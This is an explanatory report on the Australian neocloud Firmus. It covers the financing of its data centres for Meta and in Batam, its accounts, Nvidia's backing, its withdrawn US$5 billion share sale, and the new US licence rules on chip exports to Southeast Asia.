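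The lender still has to worry about Firmus itself going bankrupt, because racks seized from a shut-down data hall in Batam would be second-hand hardware with no tenant. Perera (2026), in *THE CONTINUITY STACK*, examined the agreement behind an US$8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave and concluded that the lenders were financing not only GPUs but also the ability to keep the machines running, and the customer paying, after the original operator had failed. For that, lenders need access to the building and its power, warranties that a new operator can take over, and control of the cash.

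Perera's list also includes "accepted customer capacity", meaning that the customer has agreed the machines work. Meta has signed the contract but presumably owes Firmus no rent until then. A lender will advance Firmus money months earlier because Meta has promised to pay, but it charges interest from the day it lends.

The simplest way to close the gap would be for customers to pay in advance. According to HeadTopics, Nvidia has been urging cloud companies to ask for this, but Firmus had announced no such deal by late November. Meta could afford it. The US$550 million that Firmus owes in Batam deposits is about a year's rent at Melbourne. But Meta would then take on the risk that Firmus never delivers, which it avoids under an ordinary rental, and would want a lower price in exchange.

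Contracts with the largest customers probably don't earn Firmus much profit. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* describes a strategy in which a neocloud accepts a low margin from a hyperscaler, uses that contract to finance its chips, and makes more of its profit later by renting the old chips to smaller businesses. McKinsey is unsure whether those businesses will want enough computing. Nobody knows how long the chips will keep earning money either, which Hindustan Times' *Scrapped IPO of Nvidia-Backed Company Points to Limits of AI Boom* gives as one reason investors find such companies hard to value. Sean expects Nvidia, the landlords and the builders to be paid first, and Firmus to earn its margin last, from 2027 onwards.

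### What do Firmus's accounts show?

Firmus filed its accounts for the year to June 2026 with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies. The accounts also cover some events after June.

| Item | US$ |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 50.8 million |
| Loss | 38 million or 68.2 million, depending on the report |
| Chips Firmus has committed to buy for Batam | 8.3 billion |
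| Prepayments on those chips due by December 2026 | Up to 550 million |
| Loan from the Blackstone-led group | About 1.2 billion |

HeadTopics gives the smaller loss and Sean the larger, probably because one figure leaves out a cost that the other includes. Currency doesn't explain the difference, because A$68.2 million would be about US$47 million. The omitted cost could be interest, since the US$30 million difference is about 100 days' interest on the Blackstone-led loan. It could also be a paper loss, because some of Firmus's investors can eventually demand their money back. Accounting rules often treat such shares as debt, so if the shares rise in value, the company records a loss without paying anything. The difference doesn't matter much for a company that has ordered US$8.3 billion of chips.

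The interest matters more. Nine per cent of US$1.2 billion is US$108 million a year, or about US$296,000 a day. If Meta has been paying for the whole Melbourne site since August, at something like the Batam rate, the site now earns around US$1.4 million a day, more than four times the interest. HeadTopics reached nearly the same interest figure and took it as a sign that Firmus is running out of time, but the revenue in the accounts is from before the Melbourne site began running. The existing loan probably doesn't threaten Firmus, but paying for the next set of chips is a much larger problem.

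The number of chips US$8.3 billion buys depends on what the price includes. Firmus reportedly expected the computers for Melbourne to cost A$2 billion. If that covers all 18,400 GPUs there, each one costs about US$76,000, including its share of the rack. At that price, US$8.3 billion would buy about 109,000 GPUs, less than two-thirds of the 170,000 Firmus has announced for Batam. The commitment may cover only the first batches, or Firmus may have got a better price.

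The prepayments come to less than 7 per cent of the order but almost eleven times last year's revenue. Citing records filed with the regulator, Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026) reported on 29 October that the chip commitments were in doubt because Firmus had failed to list on the stock exchange. According to Information Age, the share sale was to have provided about A$4.4 billion (US$3.1 billion) for servers and their installation in Tasmania and Southeast Asia.

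### What has Firmus promised its lenders and investors?

Two of the founders, Oliver Curtis and Tim Rosenfield, have pledged all their shares as security for Firmus's loans, and so has Curtis's father Nick, a mining executive. If Firmus defaults, the lenders can take those shares. A lender may prefer this to seizing the racks, because the company keeps its leases and customer contracts under a new owner.

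Firmus also owes some of its recent investors bonus shares because it had not listed by 30 November 2026. They will get new shares equal to 5 per cent of their holdings, and a further 15 per cent if Firmus is still unlisted six months later. An investor with 1,000 shares would then have about 1,200. The bonus costs Firmus no cash, but shareholders who don't receive it will own a smaller percentage of the company.

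If Firmus has not listed within five years, the investors can demand their money back, and six months after that they can demand it with substantial interest. Those dates fall from late 2030 onwards, depending on when each investor bought, and Firmus would still be repaying any loan for Batam then. Lenders like a company to have shareholders' money because most of it stays there permanently. Firmus's investors could withdraw some of theirs, though a lender would normally insist on being repaid first.

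Firmus could also raise cash by selling property. In its April pitch to fund managers, it proposed selling the land under its data centres as each was finished and leasing it back, Thompson and colleagues reported. The buyer would pay at once, and Firmus would pay rent for years. But Firmus has little property to sell yet, because other companies own the buildings in Melbourne, Singapore and Batam.

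Blackstone is another possible source. The headline of Macdonald's February article in The Australian Financial Review mentioned $14 billion of Blackstone funding, presumably in Australian dollars (nearly US$10 billion). Firmus has borrowed about an eighth of that. Lenders often agree to a high limit and then release the money site by site, as the borrower signs customers and finishes buildings. Firmus's search for other lenders suggests that it can't use the rest for Batam, or doesn't like the terms.

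### How much have customers promised to pay?

At least four dollar totals for Firmus's contracts are in circulation, and they count different things.

| Total (US$) | Where Firmus gave it | Period | Average per year (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 billion | Investor presentation, April 2026 | Undisclosed | – |
| 19.4 billion | Directors' letter in the annual accounts | Five years | 3.9 billion |
| 25–30 billion | Batam announcement, June 2026 | Six years | 4.2–5 billion |
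| 72.8 billion | Offer document for the share sale, as reported | Undisclosed | – |

When Firmus presented the April total, it told the fund managers to expect US$14 billion "relatively soon", which implied that the total was already out of date. Information Age's October figure of $20 billion is probably the US$19.4 billion rounded up.

The US$19.4 billion covers contracts with big technology companies. At the Batam rate of US$12–14 million per megawatt a year, US$3.9 billion a year would pay for 280–320 megawatts, about a third of the 912 megawatts in Firmus's pipeline. Most of the rest could be at Batam, where Firmus wants younger AI companies as customers. The directors might not have counted those as big technology companies.

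Adding the Batam total to the US$19.4 billion gives US$44–49 billion, which leaves US$23–28 billion of the US$72.8 billion unexplained. OpenAI's Malaysian contract, which Firmus announced in September, might account for the gap if the directors' letter left that contract out. The offer document may also have used longer periods or included customers' options. The accounts are the safer guide because auditors checked them, though auditors check a directors' letter about the future much less thoroughly than past transactions.

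Information Age puts the cost of building the sites that will earn this revenue at US$51 billion in one place and at $51 billion, without specifying the currency, in another. Australian dollars seem more likely. A$51 billion is about US$35 billion. According to The Business Times, analysts working on the share sale expected roughly US$30 billion of debt, and adding the US$5 billion Firmus hoped to raise from shares gives about the same total. US$35 billion also comes to US$41 million per megawatt for the five new sites, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Melbourne.

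A company with US$30 billion of debt would owe US$2.4–2.7 billion a year in interest at 8 or 9 per cent, and each extra percentage point would add US$300 million. The draft prospectus forecast annual earnings of US$5 billion within five years. If that was before interest, interest would take up about half of it.

### What does an hour of a GPU have to earn?

If Batam's 170,000 chips run continuously for six years, they will supply about 8.9 billion GPU-hours (170,000 chips × 6 years × 8,760 hours a year). A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. The expected revenue of US$25–30 billion works out at about US$2.80 to US$3.40 per GPU-hour.

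This assumes that every chip is a GPU, starts on the first day and earns rent around the clock. Take-or-pay contracts make the last assumption fairly reasonable, but the first two are too optimistic. Nvidia will deliver the chips through 2027 and 2028. If they run for an average of only five of the six years, customers would have to pay about US$3.40 to US$4.00 an hour to produce the same revenue.

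Spread over the assumed six years, a US$76,000 GPU costs US$1.45 for each hour it runs. Interest at 8 per cent adds about 35 cents if Firmus repays the debt evenly, and electricity adds 11 to 15 cents at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Firmus would have roughly 85 cents to US$1.45 an hour left to pay DayOne for the building, Nvidia for its share of the revenue, and its own staff, before any profit. That margin is workable, but if GPU rents fell by a dollar an hour before Firmus had signed up all its customers, most or all of the margin would disappear.

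Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told neocloud executives at a conference in October that they generally charge too little and that he could give all their capacity to Elon Musk instead, HeadTopics reported.

### What does Nvidia get, and what has it promised?

Nvidia sells Firmus its chips and owns about 7 per cent of the company, a stake worth about US$735 million at the August valuation of US$10.5 billion. It will also take a share of what customers pay in Batam over an eight-year partnership, according to w.media's *Firmus & DayOne to co-develop 360MW Nvidia AI factory in Batam* (2026). A hypothetical 10 per cent share of those payments would bring Nvidia US$420–500 million a year on top of the price of the chips.

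In return, Nvidia helps Firmus borrow by supporting its credit. *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* (Sweezy, 2026) describes an arrangement, introduced by Nvidia in July, in which Nvidia supports a neocloud's credit and gets part of its revenue. Firmus and its rival Sharon AI are among the partners. Nvidia has also committed to buy Firmus's computing if nobody else does, according to HeadTopics. Meta has similarly promised to buy the computing that Nebius cannot sell.

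Such a promise is most useful when the customer is a start-up. Suppose an AI company with two years of funding signs a six-year contract in Batam. A lender would normally give that contract little weight, because the customer may not exist by the third year. If Nvidia has agreed to take over the capacity, the lender can rely on one of the most profitable companies in the world, and Firmus can borrow on almost the same terms as if the customer were Meta. The value of the promise depends on the price Nvidia would pay and how much of the Batam capacity it covers, neither of which is public.

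Nvidia's promises elsewhere suggest that this kind of support does not provide cash early. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to US$105 billion for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will occupy. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, later said the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, adds that each building must also be complete and ready for service, which Nvidia does not expect before 2028. By 17 November Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees. Similar terms could help Firmus borrow from a bank, but they would not provide the cash for a deposit due in December.

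Nvidia is also trying to make such loans routine. On 10 August it announced preliminary agreements with six investment firms for more than US$500 billion of AI financing, as Perera describes in *THE CONTINUITY STACK*. Nvidia may guarantee part of the chips' later resale value, for up to 25 per cent of a project. Blackstone, which already lends to Firmus, is one of the six firms. The US$500 billion is a target for future deals, and none of it is set aside for Firmus.

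### Is the money going round in a circle?

Nvidia's many roles have raised concerns about "circular financing", in which Nvidia buys shares in a neocloud, the neocloud spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue. Investors see growing demand and value Nvidia more highly, which makes it easier for Nvidia to invest in the next neocloud. Outsiders then can't easily tell how many chips customers would have bought without Nvidia's help.

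Nvidia sometimes also becomes the neocloud's customer. In May 2026, Iren (2026) announced a five-year, US$3.4 billion contract to provide Nvidia with computing on Nvidia's own Blackwell chips. Nvidia also received the right to buy up to US$2.1 billion of Iren's shares. Hindustan Times lists Nvidia as a Firmus customer too.

The usual reply is that the circle is harmless if enough money comes in from outside. Perera argues that if businesses, governments and consumers pay for the AI services that run on the chips, the neocloud can repay its debts and Nvidia's guarantees stay unused. In that case, the sales are all real, and Nvidia has only helped a customer buy chips sooner.

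How much Firmus's income relies on Nvidia's support depends on the customer. Meta pays its rent mainly from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and it would have that income even if Nvidia had never invested in anything. OpenAI also has revenue, but it spends more than it earns, and Nvidia has guaranteed one of its largest campuses. The start-ups that Firmus wants as customers in Batam are the most worrying case, because Nvidia may end up supporting the customer's credit, the neocloud that serves it and the loan that pays for the chips.

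Nvidia's stake in Firmus is worth less than a tenth of the US$8.3 billion that Firmus has promised to spend on chips. Most of the money would have to come from banks, bond buyers and other shareholders, who presumably checked whether customers would pay. So Nvidia is mostly not funding the purchase of its own chips. Nvidia's promise to take unsold computing could change that, because it might cost Nvidia far more than the shares did.

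The more serious danger is that Nvidia's losses would all come at once. If demand for computing fell sharply, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in neoclouds would lose value, and it would have to pay for capacity nobody wanted. Its customers, who owed it US$81 billion in late October, might also pay late. *Huang* (Dina, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts the total that Nvidia has at stake in neoclouds at more than US$170 billion. Nvidia could probably survive losing much of that, since it made a profit of US$64.9 billion in its latest quarter. Firmus would be in a worse position, because the same fall in demand would weaken both its customers and its main backer.

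Nscale, a British neocloud, had the same problem as Firmus. It had contracts to supply Anthropic but no binding financing for the equipment, and in October Nvidia was considering billions of dollars of credit support for it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (2026). Dina reported that Nvidia was in similar talks with Firmus.

### The search for up to US$4 billion

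After the share sale failed, Firmus tried to borrow the money for Batam's GB300 chips. In late November, according to The Business Times, it was discussing a package of up to about US$4 billion with banks and investors, with Morgan Stanley in charge. Two months earlier it had hoped for about US$7.5 billion.

The package has a senior part, which Firmus must repay first if it runs short of money, and a mezzanine part, which ranks behind it and usually costs more. The senior part would consist of a bond of about US$1.5 billion and a bank loan, each lasting 69 months. The bond would pay investors around 8 per cent a year. The interest rate on the bank loan would be 3.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for borrowing in US dollars. If Firmus went bankrupt, the bondholders and the banks would have equal claims.

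At least two rating agencies have rated the bond BBB, the lowest band of investment grade, which is the range that cautious investors will buy. That is surprisingly good for a company with US$51 million of revenue. The agencies presumably looked mostly at the Batam contracts and Nvidia's support. Investors seem less convinced. *Firmus Anleihe*, an article on the German investment site AktienCheck.de, points out that 8 per cent is well above what most BBB companies pay. It is about three percentage points more than the American government pays to borrow for ten years. Microsoft, which has the highest possible rating, planned to pay at most 1.35 points more than the government on its longest bonds.

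At the Melbourne price, US$4 billion would buy about 53,000 GPUs, enough for roughly 110 of Batam's 360 megawatts. Renting out those GPUs would bring in US$1.3–1.6 billion a year. Repaying US$4 billion evenly over 69 months at 8 per cent interest would take about US$870 million a year, so the rent would cover the repayments with a reasonable margin, as long as DayOne's building and the chips were ready on time. Each month of delay would cost Firmus about US$27 million in interest and more than US$110 million in lost rent.

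The 69 months also fit the contracts. Firmus based its Batam forecast on 72 months of revenue. If the bond starts a few months before the rent does, Firmus will have repaid it well before that period ends, and the lenders won't have to guess what a GB300 will be worth in 2033.

Firmus would still need more money to pay for the whole US$8.3 billion order. It could start with a smaller campus, collect rent, and use that record to borrow for the rest. That would be slower than the plan it announced in June, and any customers with capacity in the later halls would have to wait.

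Firmus and its bankers took prospective lenders to Indonesia in November while trying to raise US$3 billion, according to The Australian Financial Review, as relayed by HeadTopics. The timing was awkward because Huang, whom Firmus's founders had met several times, resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and didn't return until the 23rd. While he was away, Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's deals were handshake agreements with Huang and that some would be lost without him, and the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Nvidia's credit. Days after Huang's return, the United States suspended chip shipments to Indonesia, which made a loan to buy chips for Batam much harder to justify. By the end of the month, Firmus had announced neither a loan nor new support from Nvidia.

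## Why did investors refuse Firmus's shares ten days after the Meta announcement?

Firmus was looking for a loan in November because it had failed in October to sell about US$5 billion of shares on the Australian stock exchange. Most of the fund managers who explained why they didn't buy thought the shares were too expensive for a company that had built so little. None of the managers quoted in the press questioned whether Meta would pay its rent.

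### How the price tripled

| Date | Event | Value of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2025 | – | A$1.85 billion (about US$1.2 billion) |
| November 2025 | Private sale of A$500 million of shares | About A$6 billion (US$3.9 billion) |
| April 2026 | Private sale of US$505 million of shares | US$5.5 billion |
| August 2026 | Private sale of US$2 billion of shares | US$10.5 billion |
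| 1 October 2026 | Public offer at A$11 a share | US$30.6 billion (A$43.7 billion) |

The first figure comes from Information Age and the second from Capital Brief. The public offer grew along with the valuation. *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 2026) reports that Firmus had planned in April to raise US$2 billion. By mid-September it wanted US$5 billion.

The last increase is a little smaller than it looks, because the US$30.6 billion presumably includes the US$5 billion of new cash buyers would have invested. Without that cash, the offer valued the existing business at about US$25.6 billion, or 2.4 times its August value. On the same basis, the August investors had paid the equivalent of about A$4.50 a share.

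In those two months Firmus announced the OpenAI contract and, two days before it set the price, the Meta contract. The contracts are the obvious reasons for a higher price, but Firmus published no dollar value for either. Lochlan Halloway, a strategist at the research firm Morningstar, saw the "wild increase in valuation" as a sign of a boom, according to The Business Times' *US$5 billion Firmus IPO divides investors after valuation trebles in two months*.

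### From full order book to withdrawal

Bank of America, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Australian broker Morgans ran the sale. On 1 October they told investors that early orders, which are not binding, already exceeded the number of shares on offer. Firmus planned to allocate about half of the shares to its existing shareholders, according to The Business Times' *Data centre operator Firmus said to plan allocating half of IPO*, so outsiders needed to buy only about US$2.5 billion worth.

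Investors could place formal orders from Tuesday 6 October. The same day, they learned that existing shareholders would be free to sell more than half of the company's stock as soon as trading began. The chief executive of CDC Data Centres, Firmus's landlord in Melbourne, also said publicly that the two companies had dropped their plan to build across Australia. Investors began withdrawing orders on Wednesday, and by that night the banks were considering cutting the share price from A$11 to A$9. Orders closed on Thursday amid talk of A$8.25. On Friday 9 October, two weeks before the shares were due to start trading, Firmus called off the sale.

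The "recent market volatility" that Firmus blamed probably explains little of the refusal. At midday on Thursday the main Australian share index was down about 0.5 per cent, while shares in Maas, the contractor that owns 3.2 per cent of Firmus, were down 23 per cent, according to IBTimes Australia's *Maas Group Shares Plunge 23 Percent to A$4.92*. American chipmakers' shares fell 3.4 per cent after a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than it had signalled, but Thursday's American trading started after midnight in Sydney, when orders for Firmus's shares had already closed.

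Firmus could perhaps have sold its shares for less. Even A$8.25 would have valued the company at about US$23 billion and given the August investors a gain of roughly 80 per cent. But at a lower price, Firmus would have had to give new shareholders more of the company to raise the same A$7.1 billion. Their stake would have been about 32 per cent at the August price, compared with about 16 per cent at A$11.

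### The end of the CDC partnership

Firmus and CDC announced in October 2025 that they would develop 1.6 gigawatts of AI factories around Australia by 2028, at a cost of A$73.3 billion. CDC's chief executive, Greg Boorer, later said on a podcast that the project was no longer under way. He described the companies as "misaligned", Information Age reported. Oliver Curtis of Firmus responded that the companies had "mutually agreed earlier this year" not to go ahead.

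Boorer and Curtis don't contradict each other, but if Curtis is right about the timing, Firmus's answer means the partnership had been over for some time while outsiders still believed in it. The plan was still in place in February 2026, when Verdict's *Firmus receives $10bn boost for Project Southgate rollout* described it as a collaboration with CDC. In mid-September, three weeks before the podcast, Dina still called the 1.6 gigawatts Firmus's flagship project at home.

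Two people involved in the sale told Reuters that investors started to pull their orders after Boorer's remark, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Firmus scraps $5 bn Australia IPO amid growing AI scrutiny*. So at least some large investors seem not to have known that the biggest plan would not go ahead. They heard this from someone other than Firmus, just as they were about to rely on the company's word for sites that did not exist yet.

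The direct loss was less than 1.6 gigawatts. Firmus's seven built or planned sites account for nearly all of its 912 megawatts of contracted capacity, so most of the 1.6 gigawatts must have been a target for later growth. CDC had no announced role in Southeast Asia, where DayOne is the landlord in Batam. Meta's racks in Melbourne are in a CDC building, but they were already running, and dropping a plan for new sites should not affect an existing lease.

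### Was too little of it built?

Kirit Hara, a portfolio manager at Merlon Capital Partners, said his firm looks at "what's actually on the table" and could not justify valuing Firmus at about A$40 billion on that basis. Only 46 of the 912 megawatts were running. At the offer price, investors would have paid about US$665 million for each running megawatt, compared with about US$41 million to build one.

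Firmus's supporters can reply that investors in a fast-growing company pay for what it will have. Customers have signed for all 912 megawatts, and the price is about US$34 million per megawatt. This is fair as long as Firmus builds that capacity, but the US$34 million doesn't include the debt needed to build it.

It is unclear whether Firmus can build on this scale. Joseph Koh of Blackwattle Investment Partners said the price assumed "near flawless execution". He preferred Goodman Group, an Australian property company with a record of finishing data centres on time and on budget.

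The speed of the Melbourne project is the best evidence in Firmus's favor, and in Batam Firmus can again leave construction to its landlord. But Melbourne is a single hall, and Firmus now has two years to open five sites in three countries, with about 20 times the capacity. Koh said there were too many unknowns to value the company. He was not certain that Firmus would fail, and said his firm would not bet against the shares either.

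### Could the profits justify the price?

The main argument for the price was Firmus's target of US$5 billion in annual earnings within five years. Reuters did not define "earnings". *You've been warned* (2026), from Fat Tail Daily, an investment newsletter hostile to the sale, describes them as earnings before interest and tax and gives 2028 as the target date.

On that reading, about half of the US$5 billion would go on interest. After tax at Australia's standard rate of 30 per cent, shareholders would have about US$1.7 billion a year. At 20 times that profit, Firmus would be worth US$34 billion. An investor who wants a return of 15 per cent a year could pay only about US$17 billion now if Firmus takes five years to reach that value, or about US$26 billion if it gets there in 2028. To justify US$30.6 billion, even on the faster timetable, the investor would have to accept a lower return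 or expect a lot of growth after 2028.

Profit would be much lower if the target were also measured before depreciation, the yearly loss in value of the chips and buildings. Computers seem to make up almost nine-tenths of the cost at Melbourne. If the same is true of the whole US$35 billion programme and the chips last six years, depreciation would be about US$5 billion a year, which would leave no profit even before interest.

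Fat Tail Daily estimates that Firmus would need A$55 billion of assets and that its lenders and shareholders would together want a return of 11 per cent a year, or A$6.05 billion after tax. The earnings target is about A$5 billion after tax, which is A$1 billion too little. But the 11 per cent figure assumes that shareholders, who want a higher return than lenders, provide half the funding, which is true only if their shares are worth the offer price. The newsletter itself estimates that shareholders would actually have put in about A$12 billion of the A$55 billion. Using that proportion, the required return is just under 9 per cent, which Firmus would barely reach. The business might therefore pay for itself if Firmus built everything on time, even if the shares were not worth A$11 each.

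Investors could learn little about any of this from the draft prospectus because its formal forecast covered only the six months to December 2026. Chen's *Firmus s'attend à une perte de 77 millions de dollars* reports that Firmus expected to lose 77 million dollars after tax in that period. Reports differ on whether these are US or Australian dollars, but they are almost certainly US dollars. Chen gives the loss in the same currency as the US$5 billion sale, Firmus's accounts are in US dollars, and Fat Tail Daily's *Firmus IPO* (2026) gives the loss as US$77 million (about A$109 million). Interest on the loan from the Blackstone-led group would make up about US$54 million of the loss.

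### Debt, a few customers and ageing chips

Hara also worried about taking on US$30 billion of debt while interest rates were rising, and Halloway pointed out that the debt was about six times Firmus's forecast earnings. John Pearce, the chief investment officer of UniSuper, one of Australia's largest pension funds, expected Firmus to keep borrowing more and selling more shares to investors.

Firmus doesn't owe US$30 billion yet, and it won't owe the full debt for any site it never builds. Its take-or-pay contracts also let it carry more debt than a company that has to find new buyers every month. But Firmus has to repay most of its debt while the first set of chips is still worth renting, whereas toll roads and power lines, which often have heavy debts too, keep earning for decades.

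The chips' loss of value therefore matters more to shareholders than to lenders. Over a six-year contract, Meta's rent can pay off the loan and cover that loss, which is all a lender needs. A shareholder paying A$11 a share was also paying for profits after the contract ends, when Firmus will either own old chips with no contract or need to borrow to buy new ones.

Firmus expects most of its revenue to come from two customers, as Thompson and colleagues noticed in April, and this also affects lenders and shareholders differently. The Straits Times reported that Maxence Visseau of the investment firm Arkevium Capital listed dependence on "a few big customers" among the things investors would no longer pay any price for. A lender may well prefer two customers, when one of them is Meta, to a long list of start-ups. But a customer of Meta's size can bargain hard over the rent, and it can build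 its own data centres when the contract ends. Firmus's shareholders would then have a much less valuable company, even though Meta had paid every bill.

### Who could sell on the first day?

When a company lists, its existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for some months, so that a flood of shares doesn't push down the price. This arrangement is called escrow. Fat Tail Daily, citing The Australian Financial Review, reported that Firmus's escrow covered only 42.4 per cent of the company. The other 57.6 per cent, including the shares held by Nvidia, Blackstone and Coatue, could be sold from the start.

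The free portion probably includes the new shares in the offer, about 16 per cent of the company. Earlier investors would then hold the rest of the free portion, about 41 per cent of the company, worth US$12–13 billion at the offer price, about two and a half times the size of the whole sale. Those who bought in August would have more than doubled their money in two months, so they had a strong reason to sell.

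The best answer to this worry is that existing shareholders were to take half of the new offer. Shareholders who were adding to their stakes would be unlikely to sell everything a week later. Nvidia also has a business reason to stay, since it wants Firmus to buy its chips. But the argument from the allocation depends on the existing shareholders' share orders being firm. If they were ready to buy half the shares at A$11, the sale failed because outsiders would not take the other half. Otherwise, the people who knew the company best also thought A$11 was too much.

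A longer escrow would have been easy to arrange and would not have cost Firmus any cash. The other objections were harder to fix.

### The case for buying

Supporters could point to Meta and OpenAI as customers and to Nvidia, Blackstone, Coatue and the trading firm Jane Street as shareholders. The Australian fund managers Wilson Asset Management and Argo had also invested. Oscar Oberg of Wilson said that three days before the withdrawal "we thought it was all going well".

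The shareholders' investment suggests that Firmus is a serious company, because some of them had looked closely at its contracts first. But it gives little support to the October price, because the shareholders had bought at valuations of US$10.5 billion or less, and a buyer at A$11 a share would have been paying more than twice as much as they did.

Morgan Stanley suggested that Firmus could be worth US$65–90 billion, more than twice the US$30.6 billion at which the offer valued its shares. The gap is much smaller if Morgan Stanley's range includes Firmus's expected debt of about US$30 billion, as bank valuations of whole companies often do. In that case, the shares would be worth US$35–60 billion. Morgan Stanley was also one of the banks selling the shares, and banks are normally paid according to how much they sell.

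Romano Sala Tenna of Katana Asset Management saw a different reason to buy. He said Firmus didn't meet his firm's tests for cash flow and earnings, but that it might still work as a short-term trade. Firmus would have been large enough for index funds, which hold every big company in the market whatever the price, and their buying might have pushed the shares up. The case for this trade depended on other buyers, so it weakened once they began to leave.

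### What the failed sale means for Meta

The Meta contract is unlikely to have changed investors' minds. Its size was not published, so nobody could add it to a forecast. Large investors probably also learned little from the announcement, because they had received the draft prospectus in the week before it. Chen was already listing Meta among Firmus's customers on 24 September, though that may refer only to Melbourne.

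The critics could be right even if Meta wanted the computing and could pay for it. Pearce told the BBC that Firmus could have been a welcome addition to the exchange "if it was correctly priced", according to KBC's *Nvidia-backed AI data centre firm scraps landmark listing over market fears*. An investor can believe that Firmus will finish every site and still refuse to pay A$11 a share. A high share price would not have mattered to Meta because it was renting machines, not buying shares.

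Other objections do apply to Meta, because Koh's doubts about the future projects and Hara's about the unbuilt capacity concern sites that Firmus must finish before Meta can use them. Maas's share price is a rough test of how far those doubts had spread. The Australian Financial Review put the early fall in Maas's market value on 8 October at about A$550 million. A cut in Firmus's offer price to between A$8.25 and A$9 would have reduced the value of Maas's stake by only A$250–350 million. Investors may have expected a deeper cut, but some of the remaining loss probably reflects worry about the construction work that Maas does for Firmus. Maas has since said that its orders stand.

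Firmus also needed the money for chips. The US$3.1 billion it had set aside for servers in Tasmania and Southeast Asia was partly for GPUs in Batam, The Straits Times reported. At the price Firmus apparently paid in Melbourne, that sum would buy about 41,000 GPUs outright. But lenders would cover part of the cost. If shareholders again paid a quarter, as they seem to have done in Melbourne, US$3.1 billion could support more than US$12 billion of spending, or roughly 160,000 GPUs. The planned total for Batam and Tasmania is 206,000.

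A disagreement over the share price can therefore delay delivery. Blackstone's US$10 billion debt facility cannot easily replace the money from the share sale, because Blackstone and Firmus announced it for the Australian programme. On the day of the withdrawal, Firmus said it would turn to private investors, and Bloomberg reported that it might seek up to US$3 billion from existing investors, nearly the same amount it had set aside for servers. A person involved in the sale told Reuters that a Nasdaq listing would follow. Private investors could still pay for the machines Firmus is to rent to Meta, but at a lower valuation the founders would own less of the company.

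## Can the chips still be shipped to Southeast Asia?

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia or Singapore, the only Southeast Asian countries where Firmus has or plans data centres. American companies are largely exempt, so Meta could ship its own chips to Batam without a licence. Firmus, which is Australian, may need one to install the same chips for Meta to rent. That depends on whether a company that rents chips counts as their "end user", which American officials have not made clear. Nvidia has also stopped server shipments to all three countries, so even buyers who need no licence may have to wait.

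The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports for the US Commerce Department, set out the new requirements in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, which means it took effect on publication and the public can comment afterwards. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, and BIS could still change the rule after that.

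Two parts of the rule affect Firmus, and both can apply to the same shipment. BIS now requires a licence for chips going to certain countries. It also restricts chips for any data centre outside the United States that rents a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

### Licences for five countries

The countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within the five countries. The seller of a rack for Batam would need a licence even if the GPUs were made in Taiwan and the rack never passed through the United States, because American law covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The law still applies after a foreign manufacturer builds such a chip into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*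 (2026) explains.

BIS decides applications case by case. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026), officials consider whether the sale would harm US national security or foreign policy, and how well the destination country controls its own exports and works with BIS on enforcement. Firmus can help its case by showing who its customers are, but it can't change Indonesia's export controls. Malaysia has been trying to look more cooperative, with its planned disclosure law and a request to Washington for a list of Nvidia's buyers in Malaysia.

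BIS has no presumption for or against approving licences for the five newly covered countries, so Firmus would not start with an advantage. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes it will approve applications for some other countries that already needed licences and refuse most applications for China.

Chips that were already in transit on 19 November and hadn't previously needed a licence could still be delivered without one if they arrived within 30 days. This exception doesn't cover the chips for Batam, which Firmus expects in 2027 and 2028.

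### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

The other control applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its head office in Macau or in any of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. BIS had already applied this ownership test to direct chip sales, as it explained in May in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

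TPP, or total processing performance, is a measure of a chip's power. To calculate it, BIS takes the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's older H100 chip does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out how much hardware it takes to pass the limit:

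| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB300 GPU | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Batam could hold about 2,360 racks, so a Chinese customer could pass the limit by using four of them, less than 0.2 per cent of the campus. Firmus's suppliers would then need a licence for any further chips they sent to that data centre, including chips for Meta. The exemption for American companies applies only to the five-country requirement and would not help, so Meta has a reason to care who else uses the site.

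Splitting the Chinese customer's machines between sites might not avoid the problem, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to share work as if they were one site.

Meta is not a restricted company, but how it uses the machines could still affect whether Firmus's suppliers need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS also counts computing that a customer uses to train models for a restricted company or to provide models to one. The suppliers could need a licence if Meta's planned cloud business used GPUs in Batam to serve a subsidiary of a Chinese company and the subsidiary's share passed the limit.

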